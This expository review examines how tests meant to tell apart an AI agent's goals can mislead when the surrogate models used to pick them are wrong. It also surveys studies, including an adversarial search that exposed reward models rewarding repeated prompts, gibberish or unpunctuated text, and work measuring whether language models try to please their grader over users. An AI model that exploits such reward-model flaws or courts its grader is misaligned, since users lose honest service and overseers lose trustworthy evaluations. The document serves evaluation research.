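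### How the scores compare in simulations

When the predictions are good, the choice of score seems to matter little. Olofsson and colleagues simulated experiments to tell apart four models of ammonia synthesis, one of which had generated the data. Within 40 added experiments, Box and Hill's score led to the right model in 81% of runs. A relative of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that uses an easier-to-compute entropy did so in 87%, and choosing experiments at random did so in 2%.

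*Optimal experiment design for model selection in biochemical networks* (Vanlier, Tiemann and colleagues, 2014) compared the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the expected gain in evidence for the right model. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.91 across many randomly generated linear models. Here too, the right model was always among the candidates.

In one problem that Olofsson and colleagues studied, on the mixing of fluids, the choice of score mattered more when the surrogates were poor. With the standard calculation, 75% of runs with Box and Hill's score found the right model, as did 72% with the related Jensen–Shannon score. With one type of surrogate, these success rates fell to 16% and 39%, and the rates of choosing a wrong model were 17% and 2%. Those results favor the Jensen–Shannon score, but under another rule for declaring a winner, it led to a wrong model in 55% of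 runs, compared with 41% for the score usually paired with that rule. The surrogates also supplied the predictions used to judge the results, so these figures reflect both badly chosen experiments and badly interpreted ones.

### When predictions are accurate on every test

Expected information gain is reliable if the surrogates are accurate enough everywhere. Duong, Helin and Rojo-Garcia (2022), in *Stability Estimates for the Expected Utility in Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, prove a theorem to this effect. In the notation for goal tests, the surrogates' average error on test x is

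Σ_g p(g) KL(p_g(·|x) ‖ q_g(·|x))

Let δ be a number that this error does not exceed on any candidate test. Then, for small enough δ,

|EIG_p(x) − EIG_q(x)| ≤ C√δ for every test x

where EIG_p uses the surrogates' predictions, EIG_q uses the agent's actual behavior under each goal, and C is the same for all tests. The theorem also requires that extreme likelihood ratios be rare. In general the square root can't be improved, and the researchers give an example in which reducing δ to a quarter only halves the error in the score.

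A bound that holds for every test also holds for the one the search selects. Suppose every estimated score is within ε of the true score. The selected test has the highest estimated score, so its estimate is at least that of the truly best test, which is at most ε below that test's true score. The selected test's own true score is at most ε below its estimate, so it is at most 2ε below the best test's true score. Duong and colleagues also prove that, if behavior changes smoothly with the design, the chosen designs converge to optimal ones as δ goes to zero.

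The theorem requires surrogates to be accurate on every design, but surrogates trained on a limited set of situations may not be. If they are perfect on 99% of levels, the other 1% still determines δ. Further training on ordinary levels would not change δ. Even training on every level might not bring δ to zero, because agents that differ only in their random seed can make different choices.

Duong and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates in three numerical examples, but they could run the true model wherever they liked. In one example, they chose where to place a sensor in a square to locate a heat source. The surrogate's score converged much more slowly near the edges, and they excluded the outer tenth on each side from the permitted sensor positions. In goal testing, the unusual situations that correspond to these edges may be the only ones that distinguish the goals.

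For a finite list of goals, a bound without the condition on likelihood ratios is available. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, bound how much conditional entropy can change when the probabilities change. Let ε now be the total variation between p_g and q_g on one test, averaged over the K goals. Their result implies that the expected information gain is wrong by at most

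ε log₂(K − 1) + h(ε)

as long as ε is at most 1 − 1/K. For two goals, only h(ε) remains. If the surrogates are certain of their actions but the agent would follow them only 99% of the time, ε is 0.01 and the score is too high by 0.08 bits. KL divergence would be infinite instead of 6.5 bits.

### Scores without logarithms

Wu, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, avoid probability ratios. They score an experiment by how far its result is expected to move the probability distribution of the unknown quantity, and they measure that distance with an integral probability metric. Such a metric is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over a chosen set of functions. Examples include total variation, MMD and the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability.

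Their main theorem bounds the error in the score for one fixed experiment. For goal tests, the bound is

Σ_g p(g) (ω(g) + ω̄) Σ_y |p_g(y|x) − q_g(y|x)|

The inner sum is the L1 error of the likelihood, which is twice the total variation. The weight ω(g) is the largest absolute value any function in the set takes at g, and ω̄ is its average over the goals. The bound is linear in the L1 error. For MMD with the usual kernels, ω is bounded, so the result needs no further conditions. For the Wasserstein-1 distance and the related energy distance, ω can grow without limit, so the bound stays finite only under further conditions, such as a prior with light tails and predictions that do not change too steeply with the unknown.

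A bound that is linear in the L1 error of the likelihoods can shrink at the same rate as one that uses the square root of their KL divergence, because Pinsker's inequality limits the L1 error to a constant times that square root. L1 error has the advantage that it never exceeds 2, while KL divergence can be infinite. But the L1 error still has to be small on every test to protect a search.

On a finite list of goals with finite distances between them, ω has an upper limit, so the tail conditions are unnecessary. With only two goals, all these metrics give the same ranking as total variation, because probability can only move from one goal to the other. With three or more, the Wasserstein-1 distance lets a tester specify that "go right" and "go to the end wall" are closer to each other than to "get the coin", so that tests that separate very different goals score higher.

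The experiments by Wu and colleagues are weaker evidence for goal testing than the theorem is. In a simple problem of dividing ten trials between two options, the Wasserstein-1 and KL scores were both highest with five trials each. In a second problem, about a user's preferences, Wu and colleagues compared 81 designs. Only two reached at least 80% of the best KL score, compared with 11 for Wasserstein-1. When the search could consider only every eighth design, it lost on average 23% of the KL score's range and 5% of the Wasserstein-1 score's range. However, each score was judged by its own values, so a search using a flatter score automatically loses less, even if the experiment it chooses is no more informative.

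In a 32-dimensional problem, they estimated information gain with a single bell curve, although the true distribution had two peaks. This estimate ranked five designs in exactly the reverse order, with the least informative first. Their Wasserstein estimate ranked the designs correctly by its own criterion, but it came from a neural network that could represent both peaks, and it used a squared distance that the theorem does not cover. All these design problems used the correct likelihood, so they don't show which score works best when the surrogate is wrong.

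A bounded score limits the effect of one extreme error, particularly when a tester adds up scores over many pairs of goals. But it cannot be used to distinguish true disagreement from false, because it depends only on the predictions. Suppose the two surrogates predict 0.99 and 0.01 on each of two levels. Every score in this section gives both levels the same value, even if the agent would behave as predicted on one level and go left on the other whichever goal it had.

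## What does a badly chosen test do to the conclusion?

When a search picks a test on which the surrogates are wrong, the test can have three outcomes. The mildest is a wasted test, where the agent would behave the same way whichever goal it had. The tester treats the result as weak evidence and loses only the time spent on the run. The second is a visible surprise, where the result fits none of the goal hypotheses, so the tester at least learns that the surrogates are unreliable. The worst is a confident wrong verdict, where the agent's behavior happens to match the surrogate's prediction for a goal it doesn't have.

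A bad test is more likely to mislead when a search has chosen it, because the search selects for large predicted differences, and these also make the result seem like strong evidence. The tester therefore needs some other reason to doubt the surrogates before treating the result as weak evidence.

Surprises are easy to miss because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other. Suppose the surrogates predict that the agent will finish a level at 2 screen widths if it has goal A and at 5 if it has goal B, with a standard deviation of half a screen. The agent stops at 3.25. If the predictions are right, a result at least this far from the predicted value would occur about once in 80 runs under A and once in 2,000 under B. Both surrogates look wrong, but Bayes' rule still favors A by 20 to 1. To notice the surprise, the tester has to check how improbable the result was under each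 hypothesis and be willing to reject them all.

### A confident wrong verdict

Suppose the agent comes to a fork. The surrogates predict that it will go left with probability 0.95 if it has goal A and 0.05 if it has goal B. In fact it would go left 90% of the time with either goal, perhaps because the right-hand path resembles a dead end from its training. The test's expected information gain is 0.71 bits when calculated from the surrogates' predictions, but its true value is zero.

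The tester starts out treating the two goals as equally likely. An agent with goal B still goes left nine times in ten, and by Bayes' rule each left multiplies the tester's odds for A by 0.95/0.05, or 19. One left raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.95, and three lefts give odds of 6,859 to 1. An agent with goal A would produce the same results, so the tester would be right about that agent only by luck.

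The tester can't tell that a test was badly chosen from the amount of information they appear to gain. Whichever way the agent goes, one goal ends up with a probability of 0.95, and the tester's uncertainty falls by the predicted 0.71 bits.

The search is also likely to choose the same test again. A result changes the probabilities of the goals but not the surrogates' predictions, so the most confident pair of opposite predictions still gets the highest score. Rainforth and colleagues warn of a similar problem in experimental design generally, where a program with a wrong model can get stuck making similar queries and collect poor data. They explain that Bayesian methods represent uncertainty within the model but not about whether the model is right. Their extreme example is fitting a straight line, where the most informative measurements always appear to be at the two ends of the range.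 Measurements taken only there cannot show that the relationship is curved.

In goal testing, a wrong verdict can also end the search. After three lefts, only 0.002 bits of uncertainty remain, so no other test can have an expected information gain above 0.002 bits, and a tester who stops when little doubt remains will run no more tests.

### Why repeating the test doesn't help

Repeating a test averages out the agent's randomness but not the surrogate's error, which is the same in every run. The table shows how often an agent with goal B would go left in most runs, leading the tester to conclude that it has goal A.

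| Number of runs | Chance of a wrong verdict if the agent goes left 10% of the time | Chance of a wrong verdict if it goes left 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With 90 lefts in 100 runs, the tester would have a good estimate of how often the agent goes left. But the tester would be using Bayes' rule only to compare 95% with 5%, and the odds for A would be more than 10^102 to 1. The tester could notice the error by comparing the results with surrogate A's prediction, but the mismatch is small, since an agent that went left 95% of the time would have about a 3% chance of doing so 90 times or fewer.

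Running different tests is more useful, provided the surrogates' errors differ between them. Even then, one overconfident prediction can outweigh several sound tests. If the surrogates predict left with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, a single run gives odds of 9,999 to 1. A test with accurate predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 gives odds of 9 to 1, so overturning the first result would take five of these.

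### The least inaccurate hypothesis wins

Both surrogates in the fork example are wrong, which makes this a case of misspecification, where none of the models in use describes the true behavior. The long-run result is still predictable. Let q be the agent's actual behavior on the test. The evidence for A over B, in bits per run, averages

Σ_y q(y|x) log₂ [p_A(y|x) / p_B(y|x)] = KL(q ‖ p_B) − KL(q ‖ p_A)

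The two sides are equal because the terms that contain only q cancel. In the example, the divergence is 3.43 bits from surrogate B's prediction and 0.03 bits from surrogate A's, so each run adds an average of 3.40 bits of evidence for A. Bayes' rule settles on the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the actual behavior, even if that hypothesis is false. Jewson (2026) reviews the general form of this result in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* and notes that collecting more data generally doesn't solve the problem.

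The result also shows how much error a tester can tolerate. If an agent with goal B went left 45% of the time instead of the predicted 5%, enough runs would still identify B, because surrogate A's prediction would be even further off. The verdict will be correct as long as the surrogate for the agent's actual goal is more accurate than its rivals on the tests used. Searching for disagreement makes this condition harder to meet, because the search may select tests precisely because that surrogate is wrong on them.

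If both surrogates are equally wrong, the conclusion is arbitrary but can still appear strongly supported. Suppose the agent goes left half the time, whatever its goal. Each run multiplies or divides the odds by 19 with equal probability. After 100 runs, there is a 92% chance that the odds are at least 361 to 1 for one goal or the other. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (2008) describes a related problem with evolutionary trees. When the candidate trees are nearly equally correct or incorrect, very large amounts of data can lead to increasing certainty in a wrong answer.

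Jewson describes one precaution, which is to raise the likelihoods to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With two goals, this multiplies each run's evidence, in bits, by w. It then takes more runs to become confident in the wrong goal, but the evidence still favors that goal.

### How one error does harm twice

The tester uses the surrogates' predictions twice, first to choose a test and then to interpret its result. An error that makes two predictions differ too much raises the test's score and exaggerates the evidence from its result.

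MacKay (1992) warned in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* that scores of this kind assume the set of hypotheses is correct, and that this might be their main weakness. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, call the effect of a wrong model on both steps a double impact.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a program that has to locate two hidden objects by measuring the strength of their signals at places it chooses. With a correct model, its measurements cluster around the objects. When some measurements are corrupted and the model doesn't allow for this, the program misjudges which areas need more exploration and fails to find the objects. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that experiments chosen with a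 wrong simulator can be ineffective or even counterproductive, and argues that both the choice of experiment and the updating of beliefs need protection from this error.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, provide a measure of the combined damage, called expected generalized information gain. In the notation for goal tests, it is

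EGIG(x) = Σ_g p(g) Σ_y q_g(y|x) log₂ [p(g|y,x) / p(g)]

The results come from the agent's actual behavior, q_g, but the updated probabilities, p(g|y,x), come from the surrogates. The measure is the average number of bits by which the test raises the probability of the agent's actual goal. It equals the ordinary expected information gain if the surrogates are right, and it can be negative if they are wrong.

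At the fork, a result that points to the actual goal raises that goal's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, a gain of 0.93 bits. A result that points to the other goal lowers it to 0.05, a loss of 3.32 bits. The test therefore helps on average only if the result points to the actual goal at least 78% of the time. In the example, it does so 90% of the time when the actual goal is A and 10% of the time when it is B, or half the time overall. The tester loses an average of 1.20 bits instead of gaining the predicted 0.71, and would have done better to skip the test.

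An informative test can still do harm if the tester overinterprets the result. Suppose the result points to the actual goal 75% of the time, whichever goal that is. A tester who used the correct likelihoods would gain 0.19 bits on average, but one who used the surrogates' predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 would lose 0.14 bits.

Catanach and Das also measure how well an experiment can reveal that the model is wrong, using the KL divergence between the actual distribution of results and the one the model predicts. At the fork, many repeated runs would provide only about 0.03 bits each against the surrogates, because surrogate A's prediction of 95% is so close to the actual 90%. The same runs would provide 3.40 bits each for A over B, so the false verdict would become convincing long before the evidence against the surrogates did.

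Both measures require the true behavior, which the tester doesn't know. Catanach and Das therefore average over plausible alternatives to the model or calculate how strongly small changes in the model affect the result. In one example, the model describes a single mass on springs, but the real system has a second mass attached. Measuring only the first mass's velocity had the highest expected information gain, but measuring both its velocity and position was better at revealing the second mass. In another example, they chose an additional sensor for a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft. How sensitive the generalized gain was to model errors varied by about a factor of four among the sensors, much more than the ordinary expected gain did. A designer could therefore improve robustness meaningfully by accepting slightly less expected information.

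### Experiments on chosen data and wrong models

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated programs that learn from data they choose themselves. They measured active learning bias, the proportion by which a program's expected loss across the whole range of inputs exceeds that of the best-fitting version of the same model.

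In the first experiments, the true relationship was a quadratic curve over inputs from 0 to 100, with random noise. One program chose 100 inputs in sequence to maximize expected information gain, while another drew them at random, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times with different curves. When the programs fitted a quadratic or cubic model, both ended up equally accurate, but the one that maximized expected information gain reached that accuracy faster. When they fitted a straight line, choosing inputs this way led to worse predictions than drawing them at random.

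The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification, which the researchers measured as the average KL divergence between the true behavior and the best-fitting model. They found the same pattern when they fitted quadratic curves to cubic ones. In this kind of regression, the best inputs don't depend on earlier results, so the program chose the same inputs however wrong the model was. The bias therefore grew because the same unrepresentative data did more harm when the model was worse. The researchers had expected a different cause, that a more mistaken model would choose worse inputs.

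Assuming more noise removed the bias. When the model assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100, choosing the inputs led to almost the same accuracy as drawing them at random. The larger value also changed which inputs the program chose, so the researchers repeated the experiment with that value and the original inputs. The improvement was nearly identical, so it came almost entirely from making the predictions less confident.

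A further experiment was closer to goal testing, because the program had to infer what simulated people valued from their choices. Each choice was between no change and one of 200 gambles. Every gamble had one possible gain and one possible loss. The program assumed expected utility theory, which weights each payoff's value by its probability. When the simulated people also followed this theory, a program that chose its gambles learned faster than one that drew them at random, and showed no bias. The researchers then made the simulated people follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The program that chose its gambles then made systematically worse predictions than the one that drew them at random. The bias again tended to increase with misspecification, though less consistently, and assuming noisier choices reduced it. In an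 additional classification problem, extra noise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

These experiments measured prediction accuracy, not how often a program chose the wrong hypothesis from a list. They are good evidence that selecting data can make a wrong model perform worse, but they don't show how often a goal test would produce a false verdict.

At the fork, a tester could assume more noise by replacing the predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 with 0.70 and 0.30. Three lefts would then give odds of about 13 to 1 instead of 6,859 to 1. But nine lefts in ten runs would still give odds of almost 900 to 1 for A, because the update assumes the extra noise is independent between runs, while the surrogate's error is the same in every run. Averaging the likelihoods over several surrogates can represent an error that persists across runs. Assuming more noise also weakens the evidence from good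 tests, as Sloman and colleagues acknowledge.

Unrepresentative data don't always make predictions less accurate. Tang and colleagues divide a program's prediction error into the error of the best available model, the program's distance from that model, and a term for how these two errors combine, which is negative when they tend to offset each other. In two of their three experiments, the method with the most accurate predictions also had the least representative data. Surrogate errors can similarly offset each other if one test wrongly favors A and another wrongly favors B, but a tester has no reason to expect this from a search that keeps choosing the same test.

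### If the update uses the right likelihoods

Choosing tests by their predicted disagreement doesn't by itself bias the conclusion. If a tester chose the fork because of bad surrogates but updated with the correct probability of 0.9 under both goals, the result would leave the probabilities of the goals unchanged, so the test would be wasted but wouldn't produce a confident wrong verdict.

The same is true of any test chosen this way. The tester chooses it using the surrogates' predictions and earlier results, which are already known. Given these, the probability of choosing a particular test is the same under every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Sloman and colleagues' experiments fit this argument, since choosing the data caused no bias when the model could describe the true behavior.

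Rainforth and colleagues make the same point about experiments in general, but add that the model used for the analysis is just as likely to be wrong as the one used to choose the data. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk likewise argue in *Optimal experimental design* (2024) that it makes little sense to choose experiments robustly and then interpret the results with the same faulty model. They describe a method that uses one model to predict an experiment's results and another to interpret them. A tester could similarly search with quick surrogates and update with more accurate ones. But the update needs the right likelihood for every goal, and testing the agent can't check the likelihoods for goals it doesn't have.

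## Has the effect been observed?

A direct measurement would need agents whose goals are known. Researchers could train one group of CoinRun agents to get the coin and another to go right, then train a separate surrogate for each goal. They could search pools of ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand levels for the largest predicted disagreement, run both groups on the selected levels, and compare the true disagreement with the predicted one. If the optimizer's curse applies, the predicted disagreement should exceed the true one by more as the pool grows. Running both groups on random levels too would show whether the search still finds more true disagreement than chance.

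None of the studies discussed here makes this measurement directly. The closest is a study of face perception, which tested its chosen stimuli on networks of known type that the search had not used. The next closest are a training method that ran the same search with an exact score and with an estimated one, and an attack on reward models that searched for disagreement and then checked the results. Work on images and sentences, and recent tests of language models, are further from a direct measurement because they used no separate surrogates that could be wrong. The simulations of active learning bias by Sloman and colleagues are also further from one, because their wrong models were fitted curves and choice rules, not surrogates trained beforehand.

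### Faces tested on a held-out copy

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared six neural networks as models of how different two faces look to people. The networks had the same architecture but different training. Some learned to recognize objects or identify people, and others learned to compress and reconstruct images. One learned inverse rendering, or recovering the settings of the graphics program that drew a face. A network's prediction for a pair of faces is the distance between its internal representations of them. Controversial stimuli are ones that an optimizer has adjusted until the networks' predictions differ.

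Each hypothesis in this study is a kind of training, and a single trained network is only one sample of it. The researchers therefore trained three copies of each network from different random starting weights. A reference copy made the predictions, a search copy simulated responses for the optimizer, and a held-out copy later stood in for the participant. The researchers then used the reference copies to identify which training the held-out copy had received. They were right more often with controversial faces than with random ones or with pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different, especially when they added noise to the responses.

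Searching for disagreement can therefore help even when the predictions come from imperfect copies. But the results also showed a small sign of the optimizer's curse. Recovery became slightly worse when the researchers dropped the search copy and optimized the faces on one copy of each network. They explain that the optimizer then concentrates on features specific to that copy's starting weights. Recovery also became worse, and varied more between runs, when they removed a function that gives diminishing returns for separating networks that are already far apart. That function plays the same role as a bounded score in goal testing.

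The harm could be greater in a goal test. The held-out copy shared its architecture and training data with the reference copy, so the simulations include only errors that vary with the random seed, whereas an agent under test usually has a different training history from its surrogates. The optimizer also had to keep each face within two standard deviations of the average on all 398 features. It scored each image ten times with small random changes in size and position, which discourages patterns that depend on exact pixels. The study reports how often recovery succeeded, not how far the predicted differences exceeded the real ones.

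The researchers then showed the faces to 90 people, 30 for each type of stimulus set. With the random and the evenly spaced faces, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than all the others. With the controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network did, and it did so again with a new set of faces and 30 more people. The test therefore singled out one network, but this doesn't show that it was the right one, because nobody knows the right answer for people. Golan and colleagues point out that the winning network had an advantage, since it was trained to invert the same graphics program that drew the faces. The second set of faces came from that program too, so it can't rule out that this advantage explains the result.

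### The same search with an exact and an estimated score

Ideally, a tester would replace the surrogates' scores with exact ones and see whether the search improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues were able to do this in small grid worlds, although they were choosing levels to train an agent rather than to test one. They searched for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that runs to the corner of a maze instead of looking for the cheese has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so a search for high regret should find levels that distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner.

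The best possible return is hard to know. The researchers either calculated it exactly with a graph algorithm or estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. They used both methods with two searches. A replay search drew levels from the training mix and kept those with the highest regret. A more flexible editing search also made small random changes to the levels it had kept and scored the results.

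With exact scores, the editing search kept agents on the intended goal in all three environments, even when only one in 100,000 levels in the training mix was distinguishing. To do the same, training on random levels required about 1% distinguishing levels in one environment and about 10% in the other two.

When scores were estimated, the editing search did worse than random levels in an environment called Keys and Chests, where the agent collects keys and spends them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that overvalued keys would waste time collecting them. With so few chests, an agent rarely got a high return by chance. The highest return on record was therefore too low on these levels, which made the estimated regret too low as well, and the search no longer favored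 them. This seems to have affected the editing search more than the replay search.

This is the clearest case here of a more powerful search doing more harm when its score is wrong. The error hid good levels rather than promoting bad ones, but either kind of error makes a ranking worse. The evidence comes from only one of three environments. In the other two, the search found distinguishing levels more often than chance even when it used estimated scores. The researchers' explanation is also tentative, and they did not test it separately.

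### A search that found errors in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues searched for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. In their controlled experiment, they used a large reward model in place of human judgment to label a set of comparisons. They then trained two smaller reward models on these labels, changing only the random seed that determined the order of the data. Both were supposed to reproduce the same judgments, so any difference between their scores was due to an error in at least one of them rather than a true disagreement.

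The search itself was a language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write a response y to a prompt x. Its reward was

R₁(x,y) − λR₂(x,y), provided that R₁(x,y) > T(x)

Here R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second reward model, and T(x) is the average R₁ of ordinary responses. The researchers set λ to 8, 10 and 12, so a low score from the second model counted heavily. Responses below the threshold always earned less than responses above it.

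For each of 128 prompts, the researchers generated four responses and kept the one with the most disagreement. An attack met their strict standard if the reward model under attack scored the response above average while the large model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. All the attacks on new prompts met this standard, as did 93% of those on prompts from training. A common way to bring out such errors is to train a language model for too long on a single reward model's score, but this met the standard only 1% to 3% of the time.

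They also attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which human annotators confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response.

| Reward model attacked | Search for disagreement | Training too long on one score | Swapping words for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
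| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Checking these failures with another language model was not always reliable. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while the human annotators confirmed 83%. The researchers suspect that the attacks also work on language models used as judges.

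These failures were hard to predict from ordinary responses. In the controlled experiment, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses the search produced. Small disagreements were mostly noise, but large ones usually meant the response was bad.

The success rates don't carry over to goal tests, because Bukharin and colleagues built their search to find bad responses. When they weighted the two reward models equally, only 16% of attacks met the strict standard. Equal weights can also favor a good response that both models rate highly, but to different degrees. More importantly, some of the disagreement that a search for goal tests could find is real. An experiment in which all disagreement is error can show that a search finds errors easily, but it can't show how often the search would choose errors over real differences.

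The researchers also repaired the reward model by adding about 1,000 of the bad responses to its training data, each paired with a better ordinary response, and retraining it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary training. It could not reveal errors that both reward models shared. It needed no new human labels, because nearly everything the search found was bad. A tester can't skip labeling in this way, because they can't observe what the agent would do with a different goal.

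### When the network is the hypothesis

Searches for disagreement have an impressive record in research on perception, where they often separate models that random stimuli cannot. In *Controversial Stimuli* (2020), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared image classifiers as models of human vision. To make an image on which classifier A sees a 7 and classifier B sees a 3, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to maximize

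min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if each classifier confidently sees its own digit and not the other. The researchers used images that scored at least 0.75.

They showed 30 people 720 such images, made using nine classifiers of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits. Another 60 people took part in a similar experiment with seven classifiers of small photographs. In the digit experiment, a generative network, which calculates how probable an image is for each digit, matched people's judgments best overall. It did worse than standard classifiers on the ordinary digits alone, so its overall lead depended on the unusual images.

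Many of those images were unusual. When the optimizer searched for images on which two standard classifiers disagreed, it typically produced patterns that one classifier confidently labeled a 7 and the other a 3, but in which people saw no digit. Even a classifier trained with extra non-digit images made this mistake. Such results are useful in this research because each hypothesis is that people classify images as a particular network does. The network's output is therefore the hypothesis's prediction, however strange the image, and if people see no digit, both hypotheses are wrong.

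In goal testing, the network is only a stand-in for the hypothesis. If a "get the coin" surrogate runs in circles on a bizarre level and the agent under test doesn't, the surrogate's prediction was wrong, but the agent may still want the coin. In both fields, at least one of two conflicting predictions must be wrong, but the wrong prediction counts directly against the hypothesis only in perception research. Even there, this is true only if the hypothesis is about a particular trained network. The researchers list their use of one copy per model as a limitation, because a copy can have quirks that others with the same design lack. If the hypothesis were about the design, the copy would be a surrogate, as in the face study.

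Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, did the same with sentences. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to the sentences. The models ranged from GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, to simple tables of how often words occur together.

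The models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices between random pairs of sentences from Reddit. Many significant differences appeared when the pairs were real sentences chosen because two models ranked them in opposite orders, and six of the nine models predicted people's choices significantly less well than other people's answers did. On artificial sentences, which an optimizer made by replacing words, eight models predicted less well than other people's answers did, and the three weakest scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

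Optimization found errors even in the best model, GPT-2. In one condition, the researchers altered natural sentences so that GPT-2 rated them at least as probable as before, while a simple word-pair table rated them much lower. GPT-2 predicted that people would choose the altered sentence at least half the time, but they chose it in only 22 of 100 pairs.

A follow-up experiment came closer to the problem with surrogates. Some of the nine models fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so they give no single probability for a sentence and researchers have to estimate it. A popular estimate adds up how predictable each word is from all the others. Golan and colleagues had developed an alternative that builds the sentence word by word in many random orders. On random natural sentences, the popular estimate predicted people's choices at least as well as the alternative did. The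 researchers then optimized sentences to make the two estimates disagree, and on these the popular estimate failed badly. In some cases it gave a higher probability to a string of unrelated long words than to something resembling a sentence, while all 30 participants chose the one resembling a sentence.

Both estimates used the same network, so the error came from the method of reading a prediction from it. The search for disagreement exposed this error, which had not shown up on ordinary sentences. The researchers were looking for such errors and had people to judge the results. A tester who used only the popular estimate could have blamed the network instead.

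### Tests of language models without surrogates

A tester with access to several agents can select situations by how differently the agents actually behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* to look for flaws in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They generated more than 410,000 requests that bring two values into conflict, then collected answers from 12 language models. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

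No surrogate was needed to predict these answers, but they still had to be scored. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it. An automated classifier then matched the 12 answers to this scale. The disagreement score was the higher of two standard deviations, one for the ratings on each value. Of 300,000 distinct requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced wide disagreement.

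The risk of error therefore moves from the surrogates to the classifier. A search for high scores will favor requests where the classifier scored similar answers differently. This happens more easily when fewer models are compared. The researchers selected requests with a standard deviation of at least 1.5. If all 12 models give equivalent answers, one wrong score can reach that threshold only if it is off by the full six points. With two models, an error of three points is enough, and some of the researchers' subsets had only two models.

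A separate check suggests much of the disagreement was real. Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. The table shows how often a majority of the judges flagged an answer as non-compliant or ambiguous, in samples of 1,000 requests each.

| Requests | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
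| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If the high scores were mostly classifier errors, the selected requests should have been flagged at rates close to the random sample's. But the judges were also language models, and any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. The check also doesn't measure how many individual requests were selected by mistake. For goal testing, a difference in behavior doesn't establish a difference in goals, because the 12 models also differ in ability and training.

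A tester can also build the opposite predictions into the experiment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether a language model tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores it in training, or the people it is meant to serve. The two goals usually lead to the same behavior. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative, and in the other's, the preferences are reversed. Their measure is

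R(grader wants f, users want the alternative) − R(grader wants the alternative, users want f)

where R is how often the model uses style f. A model that follows the grader should have a positive gap, and one that follows users a negative gap. These predictions come from the meaning of the goals, so no surrogate has to simulate them.

Predictions of this kind can still be wrong, and an earlier version of the experiment failed for that reason. Its documents described only one party's preference. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, behavior changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The reason was visible in the models' written reasoning. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Documents that put two parties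 in direct conflict block that inference.

Højmark and colleagues then checked the new version on three models trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. For one coding style, for instance, the model trained to please graders had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favor. Results across four kinds of task were mostly right, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of them. The researchers attribute this to training that instilled the new goal only weakly in a model that already favored graders. Their explanation is plausible, and it points to a difficulty for any direct measurement of the optimizer's curse. When a test gives the wrong answer about an agent whose goal is supposedly known, the fault may lie with the test or the agent.

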